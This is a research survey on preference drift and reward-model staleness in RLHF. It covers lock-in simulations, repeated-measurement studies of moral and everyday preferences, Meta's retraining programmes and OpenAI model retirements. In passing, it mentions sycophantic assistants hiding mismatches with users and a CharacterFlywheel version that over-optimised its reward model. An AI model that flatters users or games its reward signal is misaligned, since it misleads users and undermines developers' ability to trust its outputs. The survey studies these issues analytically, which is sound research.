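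The standard simulation has 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, 60 dimensions of value and 10,000 time steps. E drifts by 0.002 per step, α and λ are both 0.1, and w is 0.05. None of these numbers comes from measurements of people, so the results can show the direction of an effect but not how large it would be.

The effect of α is easiest to see if E moves in a straight line at speed v, leaving out noise and neighbours. Once things settle, M trails V by v/λ, so the assistant pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. To keep up with E, the user's own learning has to supply v and also make up for that pull. The user's distance from E is therefore

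(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With the standard values, that distance is 0.04 without an assistant and 0.08 with one. Raising α to 0.5 makes it 0.24.

Strong influence therefore delays adaptation most when the assistant updates slowly, because the delay depends on the ratio of α to λ. This matches the simulations, in which recovery times after a sudden change in E rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and faster updating removed much of the delay.

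Tomašev and colleagues describe the worst cases as lock-in. In one run of 150 steps, they moved E abruptly at step 30. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α at 0.5 remained far from E, in what the researchers call a persistent state of maladaptation. Their equations suggest a long delay rather than lock-in, because both groups' distances from E keep shrinking towards zero. With the standard values for the other parameters, and again without noise or neighbours, the strongly influenced users would still have a little over a third of the distance to cover at the end of the run, compared with about 6% for the others.

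The outcome differs in kind only if λ is zero, meaning the model is frozen. M then never moves, and V settles at a weighted average of M and E. With α at 0.1 and w at 0.05, users get only a third of the way to the new E, however long they have. With even slow updating, users in this simulation eventually reach the new E after a one-off change.

Users in the simulation also have little reason to abandon an outdated assistant. The probability that they rely on it is exp(−5‖V − M‖²), which depends only on how well the assistant matches the user, not on how well either matches E. Under the steady drift above, the gap between V and M is 0.02 whatever the value of α, so users rely on the assistant 99.8% of the time even when both have fallen well behind E. The researchers call this a trust trap. They add that a sycophantic assistant, one that tells users what they want to hear, could make the trap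 harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

An extended version lets society follow its members, so that E also moves towards the average of everyone's values at a rate κ. The speed at which E advances then falls from v to

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

If κ equals w, society advances at half its full speed without assistants, at a third with assistants at the standard α, and at a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowdown "double stagnation" because users hold back institutions, which then give users less to adapt to.

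They also prove that, under steady drift, total error always rises with α, so the best fixed level of influence is zero. This follows almost directly from how they define influence, because the assistant in the model has no knowledge of E and can only pull people backwards. A real assistant might also tell its user about changed circumstances or good arguments, which would act like a larger w, but the model omits this. The model also assumes that E always marks the right direction of change. The researchers acknowledge that norms can become more harmful, for example by weakening protection of human rights, and that an anchor to older values could then be a safeguard.

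Their proposed remedy, adaptive alignment, reduces α whenever the user is far from E. In simulation this frees the user, but if λ stays low, M remains near the old values and pulls the user back once α rises again. Raising λ at the same time prevents this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, which no developer can observe, and the researchers say that real systems would need some proxy for it. M is more like the memory some assistants keep of each user than a reward model shared by millions.

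### When updating causes the lock-in

In that model, users correct themselves through experience, which always influences them equally strongly. If people instead grow more certain every time an AI system agrees with them, updating the system on their views can make matters worse. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this possibility.

One language model and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes noisy measurements of it and sees the language model's estimate, which combines the users' estimates. Each estimate has a degree of confidence, and combining estimates adds their confidences. The language model discounts each user's confidence by a factor a, and users discount the language model's by a factor b.

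Users treat the language model as an independent source, although its estimate already contains theirs. Each user therefore counts the same evidence again and reports inflated confidence, which the model then passes back. Each round trip multiplies this repeated confidence by (N − 1)ab. If that product is below one, the repeated confidence shrinks and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above one, the repeated confidence grows exponentially. New measurements add only a constant amount per step, so they soon count for almost nothing, and the group becomes certain of whatever the early measurements happened to suggest.

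Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then almost surely never reaches the truth. The theorem as printed refers to each user's private average, but that would converge anyway, so it must be about the combined belief. In simulations with the product at 0.9, the group converged on the truth. At 1.0, it was still moving toward the truth but was overconfident. At 1.1, all 15 runs ended at a false value. Qiu and colleagues consider the condition weak because, with 100 users, it holds if both discount factors exceed 0.1.

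How weak the condition is depends on the assumption that confidence adds up across users. If the language model averaged its users' confidence instead, a would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become b > 1, so users would have to trust the language model more than themselves. A reward model seems closer to averaging, because the fitted gap between two scores stays the same if ten times as many raters split 70 to 30. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows. RLHF can also amplify a majority preference, since a low τ turns 70% support into near-certain output, but Qiu and colleagues' model does not include this effect.

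The researchers then replaced the equations with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on four disputed questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. After each announcement, the simulated people revised their views according to how much trust the researchers had assigned them. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four questions collapsed towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

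This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The simulated people received no new information except the announcements, so little could have made their opinions diverge again. The same language model also simulated every person, and its biases may have determined where opinions settled. Qiu and colleagues list simulations with new evidence as future work.

Their data on real users come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when concepts drawn at random lie far apart on the tree. They applied it to the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

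They first checked whether diversity fell over the year. On the main measure, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then looked at the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, reasoning that a new version has learned from more recent human data. Most other influences on users change smoothly, so a sharp bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures clearly supported this for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the third.

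The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The logs are compatible with a feedback loop but do not show that one exists. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent data, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur. The concepts in people's messages show what they asked about, which may have little to do with what they believe. The researchers recommend randomised experiments, ideally run by companies with their own chatbots.

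### Following or forecasting nine centuries of change

Training on people's present values may entrench them. An alternative is to forecast how those values will change and train on the forecast. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project with the same lead author, uses history to compare the two approaches. The researchers took Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained them further on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of those periods. To compare two models' values, the researchers ask each model 5,104 moral questions, reduce its answers to 19 numbers and measure how similar the two sets of numbers are.

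The benchmark tests a method on one century after another, using preference labels from a stand-in for the people of each century. It has three tasks. PG-Follow scores how closely the trained model matches each century. PG-Predict gives extra credit for resembling later centuries. To simulate the model's influence on people, PG-Coevolve also trains the stand-ins on the model's output, then scores how far the stand-ins have advanced towards the values of later centuries.

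The simplest method, called lifelong alignment, is scheduled retraining that applies RLHF or DPO again to each century's labels. The alternative extrapolates the trend in past labels on the same pairs of responses and trains on the predicted labels.

Forecasting had no consistent advantage over plain retraining. With DPO, plain retraining scored higher even on PG-Predict, at 31.7 against 31.3 for the best forecast. With RLHF, also on PG-Predict, a forecast that allowed for curved trends scored 29.5, against 23.3 for the best plain retraining. On PG-Coevolve, the curved-trend forecast with DPO scored highest, at 39.0, but plain retraining with RLHF scored nearly as high, at 38.6.

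Some of these differences probably have little to do with values. In five of six comparisons, RLHF did better when each century's training began from the original model than when it continued from the previous century's policy. The largest gap, on PG-Predict, was 27.2 against 5.1. Wolf and colleagues also found that continuing from a damaged policy is dangerous, although their judge never changed. Some scores are missing because training had destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. With DPO, continuing from the previous policy was slightly better every time. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

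ProgressGym depends on its historical models holding the values of their centuries, but its own evaluation suggests that they reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. All of them began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and the historical texts are almost entirely in English and come from the small part of each population that wrote. ProgressGym says it takes no position on the direction of moral progress, yet two of its three tasks reward a model for resembling later centuries, as if later values were better. Each time step also lasts a hundred years, so the benchmark can't test how a method copes with changes between rounds of retraining, which may be only months apart.

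## Repeated measurements of people: how fast preferences change

Researchers who simulate changing preferences choose how fast they change. Measuring the speed in real people requires asking the same person the same question more than once. Few researchers have done this with judgements about AI responses, so the best available rates come partly from studies of moral dilemmas, everyday tastes and political attitudes.

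### The same case many times in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, time on the waiting list and the years of life they would gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, each of the six appeared twice per session.

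Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three divided the participants. On those, the average person gave their more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any pair. These percentages look high partly because they count whichever answer a person gave more often, so someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would still score about 59%. The reported means and spreads imply that any two of a person's answers to the same one of these pairs differed about a fifth of the time, although nothing about the patients had changed.

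Carelessness does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. They also took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one pair of patients). Their answers varied most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, so developers can't simply leave them out.

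Repeated measurements also let us tell whether a split comes from raters who disagree with each other or from raters who each waver, which we can't tell from fitted scores. On one of the kidney pairs, participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. If each participant had been choosing at random, individual stability would have been near the 59% expected from coin tosses, but it was 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people who each had a fairly firm view.

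When a reward model is trained on many people's judgments, individual wavering largely cancels out. Suppose 1,000 people judge the same pair of responses twice and 200 of them switch, with no tendency in either direction. The share preferring each response would typically change by only about 1.4 percentage points.

### Standards that change during grading

People can also revise the standard they judge by. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models grade a model's outputs. For most of them, the model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to mark outputs as good or bad and choose the criteria for a set of automatic checks.

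Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, a change the researchers call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two twice mentioned giving a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a person's ratings can look consistent even after their standard has changed.

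The study had nine participants and essentially one task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. The researchers also did not count how many earlier grades the new criteria would have reversed. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to this particular model's outputs. If they are right, criteria drift depends on which responses raters see rather than on how much time passes. It would return whenever training or a new model brings unfamiliar responses, which is also when policy shift makes new labels necessary. A developer who then pooled old and new labels would be mixing labels made under two different standards.

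### Telling noise from change

Someone who chooses A in January and B in June may have changed their mind or may have been wavering all along. Across many people, a shift in the overall share choosing A suggests real change, because noise moves answers in both directions and leaves the share roughly the same. But real changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so a stable share doesn't rule them out.

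Timing is more informative. Noise lowers the correlation between two sets of answers by the same amount whether the gap is a month or a year, whereas real changes accumulate. Let ρ be the reliability of a single answer, meaning the correlation between two answers given while people's underlying views are the same. Let φ be the correlation between those underlying views in one survey and the next. If change proceeds steadily and the noise is independent each time, then

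correlation between surveys one interval apart = ρφ

correlation between surveys two intervals apart = ρφ²

Dividing the second correlation by the first gives φ. If both correlations are 0.6, φ is 1, and all the inconsistency is noise. If they are 0.6 and 0.45, φ is 0.75 and ρ is 0.8, so some of the inconsistency is real change in people's views. Two surveys would give a correlation of 0.6 in either case, so it takes at least three to distinguish change from noise.

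Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session of a person's choices and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models from the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 88% for an artificial participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, models of a person with fixed priorities who wavers on close calls would also agree less often than the artificial participant's, so the comparison does not separate change from noise.

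*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that, for the least stable participants, models trained on their answers made more errors as time passed. Wavering alone would not produce this pattern. Some participants came to consider fewer factors in their decisions, which may be a real change in moral outlook, but people who answer similar questions repeatedly may also look for shortcuts.

### Everyday preferences over thirteen weeks

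*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times, about two weeks apart. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

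For their main estimate, the researchers used the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that standard, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The percentage of events depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 69.6% for moves of at least one point and falling to 6.6% for moves of at least four.

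Some of this movement must be noise. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three or more points at random, the same 17.5% of events would qualify. But an average of 2.2 ratings would then move that much in a qualifying event, and the actual average was 2.6. The changes therefore cluster more than independent noise would, perhaps because an event affects related preferences together, or because some participants answer more erratically than others. The delayed and cancelled events could serve as a comparison group, but Li and colleagues leave them out of this estimate.

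The participants also forecast their own future ratings. Li and colleagues note that these forecasts allow a direct test of projection bias, the theory that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. The theory predicts that the forecasts will change less over time than the ratings people later give. Li and colleagues calculated their 17.5% figure from the ratings alone, so it doesn't measure how well people foresee their own changes.

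Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They don't represent the public well, but they may be fairly representative of the people who label data for reward models. They had also picked the six preferences because an event might affect them, so preferences in general probably change less. A taste for spicy food is also quite different from a preference between two chatbot answers, so the results may not apply to the latter.

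### Outdated preferences in long conversations

Li and colleagues used these rates to build a benchmark that tests whether language models detect changes in a user's preferences. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations. One user at first likes philosophical questions in the style of Socrates. After becoming a chief executive, she prefers direct frameworks but doesn't say so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose among five answers. When a preference has changed, one of the answers usually fits the old preference.

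The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrong without the conversation history. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

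This bias towards old preferences is real but small. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what the user wanted, whether or not it had changed. A follow-up on 200 questions better isolates the problem of updating. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% when given only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. In a related task, three human annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

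Language models invented the simulated users' changes, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would misjudge a real person. But they suggest that a long record of conversations is a poor substitute for asking people what they want now.

### Wishes about AI after 22 months

Thirteen weeks is long for a study of this kind. The controlled studies of chatbot users described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) last three to twelve weeks. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a much longer period by returning to the participants of PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models. In late 2023, 1,500 people described in their own words how an AI model should behave, then rated models' answers. About 22 months later, 530 of them took part again.

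Participants' use of AI had increased sharply. The share who used a language model daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their wishes had changed much less. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, 47% made some change, usually a small one. The researchers sorted the wishes into 20 topics. Only the wish for personally tailored guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people, or about four points a year.

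This method probably overstates stability, because agreeing with one's earlier words is easier than writing from scratch, and people who edit an old text start from its ideas. Only about a third of the original participants returned, and they may differ from those who didn't.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the old ratings were still useful. They used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the pooled PRISM ratings from 2023. The returning participants then saw one answer each from this model, the unmodified model and two personalised models, without knowing which was which. They chose the model trained on the pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the unmodified model 22.0%. One personalised model, which also learned from each person's own old ratings, did slightly better, at 31.8%.

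Ratings nearly two years old therefore still improved the model, as judged by the people who had given them. Much of the improvement may have come from length, because the trained models wrote longer answers and the pooled version's advantage shrank greatly once the researchers adjusted for this. They also had no model trained on ratings from 2025, so the experiment can't show how much value the old ratings had lost.

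### Settled attitudes and a fast exception

The best evidence over longer periods comes from social surveys. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. They tested 183 attitudes and behaviours using the same logic as the three-survey comparison above. The results varied by question, but most fitted a settled dispositions model, in which adults fluctuate around a stable position, better than a model in which they keep updating their views. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

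Same-sex marriage is such an issue. In Gallup polls, Americans' support for its legal recognition rose from 27% in 1996 to 68% in May 2025, an average of 1.4 points a year. The rise was not steady, and support was higher in 2022 and 2023, at 71%.

A population's views can change because individuals change their minds or because younger people replace older ones who thought differently. For a rough estimate of the effect of replacement, suppose that 1.5% of adults die each year, that as many people reach adulthood, and that support is 40 points higher among the new adults than among those who die. Replacement then adds 0.015 × 40 = 0.6 points a year. To produce the whole rise of 1.4 points a year, the gap would have to be 93 points. On these assumptions, more than half the rise must have come from people who changed their minds.

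Developers can find out whether people have changed their minds by asking the original raters again, but they need new raters to detect shifts caused by some people leaving and others joining. A chatbot's users can also turn over much faster than a country's adult population. Suppose a third of the users are replaced within a year, and the share who prefer a certain kind of answer is 20 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among those who left. The share among all users then rises by almost seven points, even if nobody changes their mind.

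### What people say and what they reward

Kirk and colleagues found stability in what people say they want, but a reward model learns from what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the two using the original PRISM data. Before chatting, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, from 0 to 100. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

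The answer depended on how the researchers measured each quality. People who gave a quality high priority favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on proxies for it computed from the text. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as these proxies were.

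Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. By contrast, their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

Someone could want "clear and informative" answers in both 2023 and 2025 but prefer three paragraphs in 2023 and three sentences in 2025. Repeating a survey about general priorities would miss that change. Asking the same people to compare responses again could detect it, if they judged the same responses or ones that differed in the same ways. Kirk and colleagues had participants write new prompts and judge new models, so even their study doesn't show whether people would still make the choices they made in 2023.

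Two measures of a person's preferences can disagree even when they are taken minutes apart. Participants in PRISM-X rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Their behaviour matched these judgements even less often, as the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they rated or ranked highest in only 30% to 39% of cases. A developer who uses ratings in one round and behaviour in the next could easily mistake the difference for a change in preferences.

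Updating each person's recorded preferences also takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how much they reward length and several other features, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11 points.

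### From rates to refresh intervals

When τ is low, the refresh interval depends mainly on how soon the majority changes sides. If support for A starts at s per cent and falls by a steady r points a year, the majority changes sides after (s − 50)/r years. At 1.4 points a year, a 55% majority lasts about three and a half years and a 70% majority lasts about 14. At four points a year, the 55% majority lasts a little over one year and the 70% majority about five.

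The damage then builds up gradually. At a tie, a frozen model still gives half the people what they prefer. If opinion moves 1.4 points a year, the gap between the share of people a refreshed model would satisfy and the share the frozen model satisfies then grows by 2.8 points a year. These calculations treat every shift as a shift in choices between two responses, but none of the long-term studies measured such choices directly. The intervals below also cover only changes in people's preferences. Policy shift, new facts and new users may each require new labels much sooner.

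| Kind of preference | Measured rate | Refresh interval it would call for (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Close moral judgements, over two weeks | Two answers by the same person differ about a fifth of the time | None; use more raters or repeated ratings |
| Standards for grading outputs, within 40 minutes | Five of nine people changed their criteria | Whenever a model produces new types of output |
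| Everyday preferences around a planned event, over two weeks | Large moves after 17.5% of events, including noise | For a personal assistant, ask after major events; no interval established for a shared reward model |
| Stated wishes about AI behaviour, over 22 months | 92% still endorsed their old statement; the one topic that rose significantly gained about 4 points a year | One to five years |
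| Concrete features of responses, such as length | No repeated measurement of the same choices | Unknown until raters judge old pairs again |
| Most social attitudes of adults, over four years | Mostly fluctuation around a stable position | More than four years |
| US support for same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2025 | 1.4 points a year on average | About 3.5 to 14 years |

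## Production records of scheduled retraining

Some developers already retrain their reward models every few weeks, much more often than the measured rates of human change would require. Meta has described two such programmes in detail, one for its Llama 2 chat models and one for a later social chatbot. In both, Meta collected new comparisons mainly because the model had changed, not because people had.

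### Weekly batches for Llama 2

To train the chat version of Llama 2, Meta hired annotators who wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions as the data came in.

*Llama 2* gives policy shift as the reason for the weekly schedule. Each improved version of the model wrote different responses, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not exposed to them. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's responses before each new round of tuning. The paper cites earlier research on models that become too specialised to support the claim about accuracy.

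Meta first trained its reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons and kept these in the training mixture after it had collected its own. They included about 166,000 from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 from Bai and colleagues' project, and 177,000 judgements of summaries from a 2020 OpenAI project. Meta saw no harm from the older data and thought it might make the reward model harder to exploit. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling works best when the judge stays the same. The judges here were different people at different companies, but their standards were apparently close enough for the old comparisons to remain useful.

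### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's other programme, which trained the language model behind a service that lets millions of users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers started from Llama 3.1 and made 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one every five weeks.

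Meta aimed to increase engagement, which is not the same as users' approval. It measured engagement's breadth, based on how regularly people used the product, and its depth, or how much active users did. A model can't be trained directly on either measure, so annotators compared pairs of responses for how engaging they were, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. In static annotation, annotators read an existing conversation and judged the last response. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character and judged each response as it came.

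Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth of engagement in randomised week-long tests, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The exception was version 12, which reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on users' conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation, which frequent retraining had not prevented. From then on, the developers treated it as a warning if a new version's responses scored higher in more than 65% of cases.

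They also tested reward models from four dates in late 2024 on the batches of comparisons from all four dates. Each model was trained on every batch up to its date. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices each model predicted correctly, first for static and then for interactive annotation. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
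|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

A reward model only 25 days old was right 57% of the time on new static comparisons and did no better than chance on new interactive ones. But training on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch without noticeably lowering it on earlier batches. Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches don't conflict, which they attribute to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

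### Why accuracy fell on new batches

Preference change is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Suppose the new batch matched the old one except that annotators had reversed their verdicts on a random share q of the pairs. Accuracy on static comparisons would then fall from 72.5% to (72.5 − 45q)%, so a fall to 57.2% would require about a third of the verdicts (q = 0.34) to reverse in 25 days. The fastest change found in people's stated wishes about AI is four points a year, or about one point over the whole period from September to December.

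Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as the reward model ages. The September model scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the three later static batches. If people's views had changed steadily, each score should have been lower than the last. If annotators had reversed their verdicts on similar pairs, a reward model trained on the new verdicts should have become worse at predicting the old ones.

All of this fits policy shift better, since each batch contained responses from newer models to newer conversations. One of the randomised tests also supports this explanation. The developers trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Depth of engagement was 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher for the copy trained on recent prompts. However, recent conversations also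 come from newer users with newer interests, so the advantage may not be due to policy shift alone.

The table cannot rule out preference change either, because annotators did not judge the same pairs again later. They might have liked emojis in September, when responses contained few, and grown tired of them by December, when responses were full of them. A reward model could learn both preferences without conflict by treating the two kinds of response differently. Meta made a similar change deliberately when version 12 overused emojis, revising its annotation guidelines and data to reduce them. Guidelines that otherwise stay the same are meant to keep labels stable, so the public's taste could change without affecting the labels.

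Another problem with the table is that the main text doesn't say whether the developers kept the test pairs out of the training data. If they did not, a reward model would do well on every batch it had seen and about equally badly on every batch it hadn't, which is roughly the pattern in the table. A separate experiment gives reason to take this possibility seriously. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample, and the developers trained reward models on one part of the sample and tested them on the rest. The reward models that score one response at a time, like those in the table, matched a randomly chosen annotator's verdict only 59% to 60% of the time, though they reached 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

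A score in the high fifties may therefore be close to normal for unfamiliar static pairs with one noisy label each. If so, much of the apparent drift would not be real drift. The two datasets differ, so this is only a possibility. To tell the explanations apart, the developers would need to hold out pairs from every batch and have annotators judge September's pairs again in December.

### Are models replaced before values move?

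A defender of RLHF could argue that slow preference change hardly matters because developers replace whole models quickly. The release and retirement dates of OpenAI's recent models allow a rough test of this argument. The release dates below come from endoflife.date, a tracker that volunteers can edit. The retirement dates come from OpenAI and refer to a model's removal from the API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their own software.

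| Model | Released | Leaves ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months, with a short break | January 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months | December 2026 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months | April 2027 (scheduled) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 months | No date announced |
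| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 2026 (scheduled) | Just under 6 months | No date announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 5½ months | No date announced |

The ChatGPT date for GPT-5.1 comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the date for GPT-5.2 comes from the release note reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gave 14 October as the retirement date for GPT-5.5, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) gives 23 December for GPT-5.6 Sol.

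The claim holds up well for ChatGPT. At 1.4 to 4 points a year, opinion moves by half a point to two points over a model's lifetime of four to six months, enough to overturn only the narrowest majorities. A model's behaviour stays the same for even less time than that. OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat without changing its name, making its answers more focused and getting it to correct users when agreement wouldn't help them.

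Models last much longer in the API. GPT-4 was available there from March 2023 until October 2026, about 43 months, in which opinion would move by 5 to 14 points at the same rates, enough to reverse a 55% majority. Other companies' models fall in between. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists a tentative retirement date of 30 November 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. A company that builds its product on one fixed version can therefore give its customers a model that reflects preferences several years old, even if the developer has released newer models since.

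A new model can also be trained on old judgements. Some of the comparisons used to train Llama 2's reward models were about three years old when Meta released the model in 2023. CharacterFlywheel likewise kept adding Llama 3.1's preference data to maintain performance on standard benchmarks, though only in a small DPO step.

If most of the pooled comparisons predate a change of opinion, as in the earlier examples, a new model can still favour the old majority view when it is released. Replacing the model every six months would not help until the newer comparisons outweighed the older ones.

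According to TechRadar, OpenAI said that it will generally retire models two generations back, and that doing so frees computing power for more capable ones. OpenAI doesn't present this schedule as a way to keep up with preferences, and it would presumably keep replacing models at the same pace even if preferences never changed.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, some ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back, although the staleness argument predicts that people will become less satisfied with an old model as time passes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that month, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, including GPT-4o. VentureBeat later described how this disrupted people's work. After paying customers protested, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o came back only for paying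 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) later said that these users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm. With these changes in place, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

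That percentage understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o. If access was still limited to paying subscribers, most of the users counted could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them organised a campaign, and *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, attributed the revolt partly to the newer model's colder personality.

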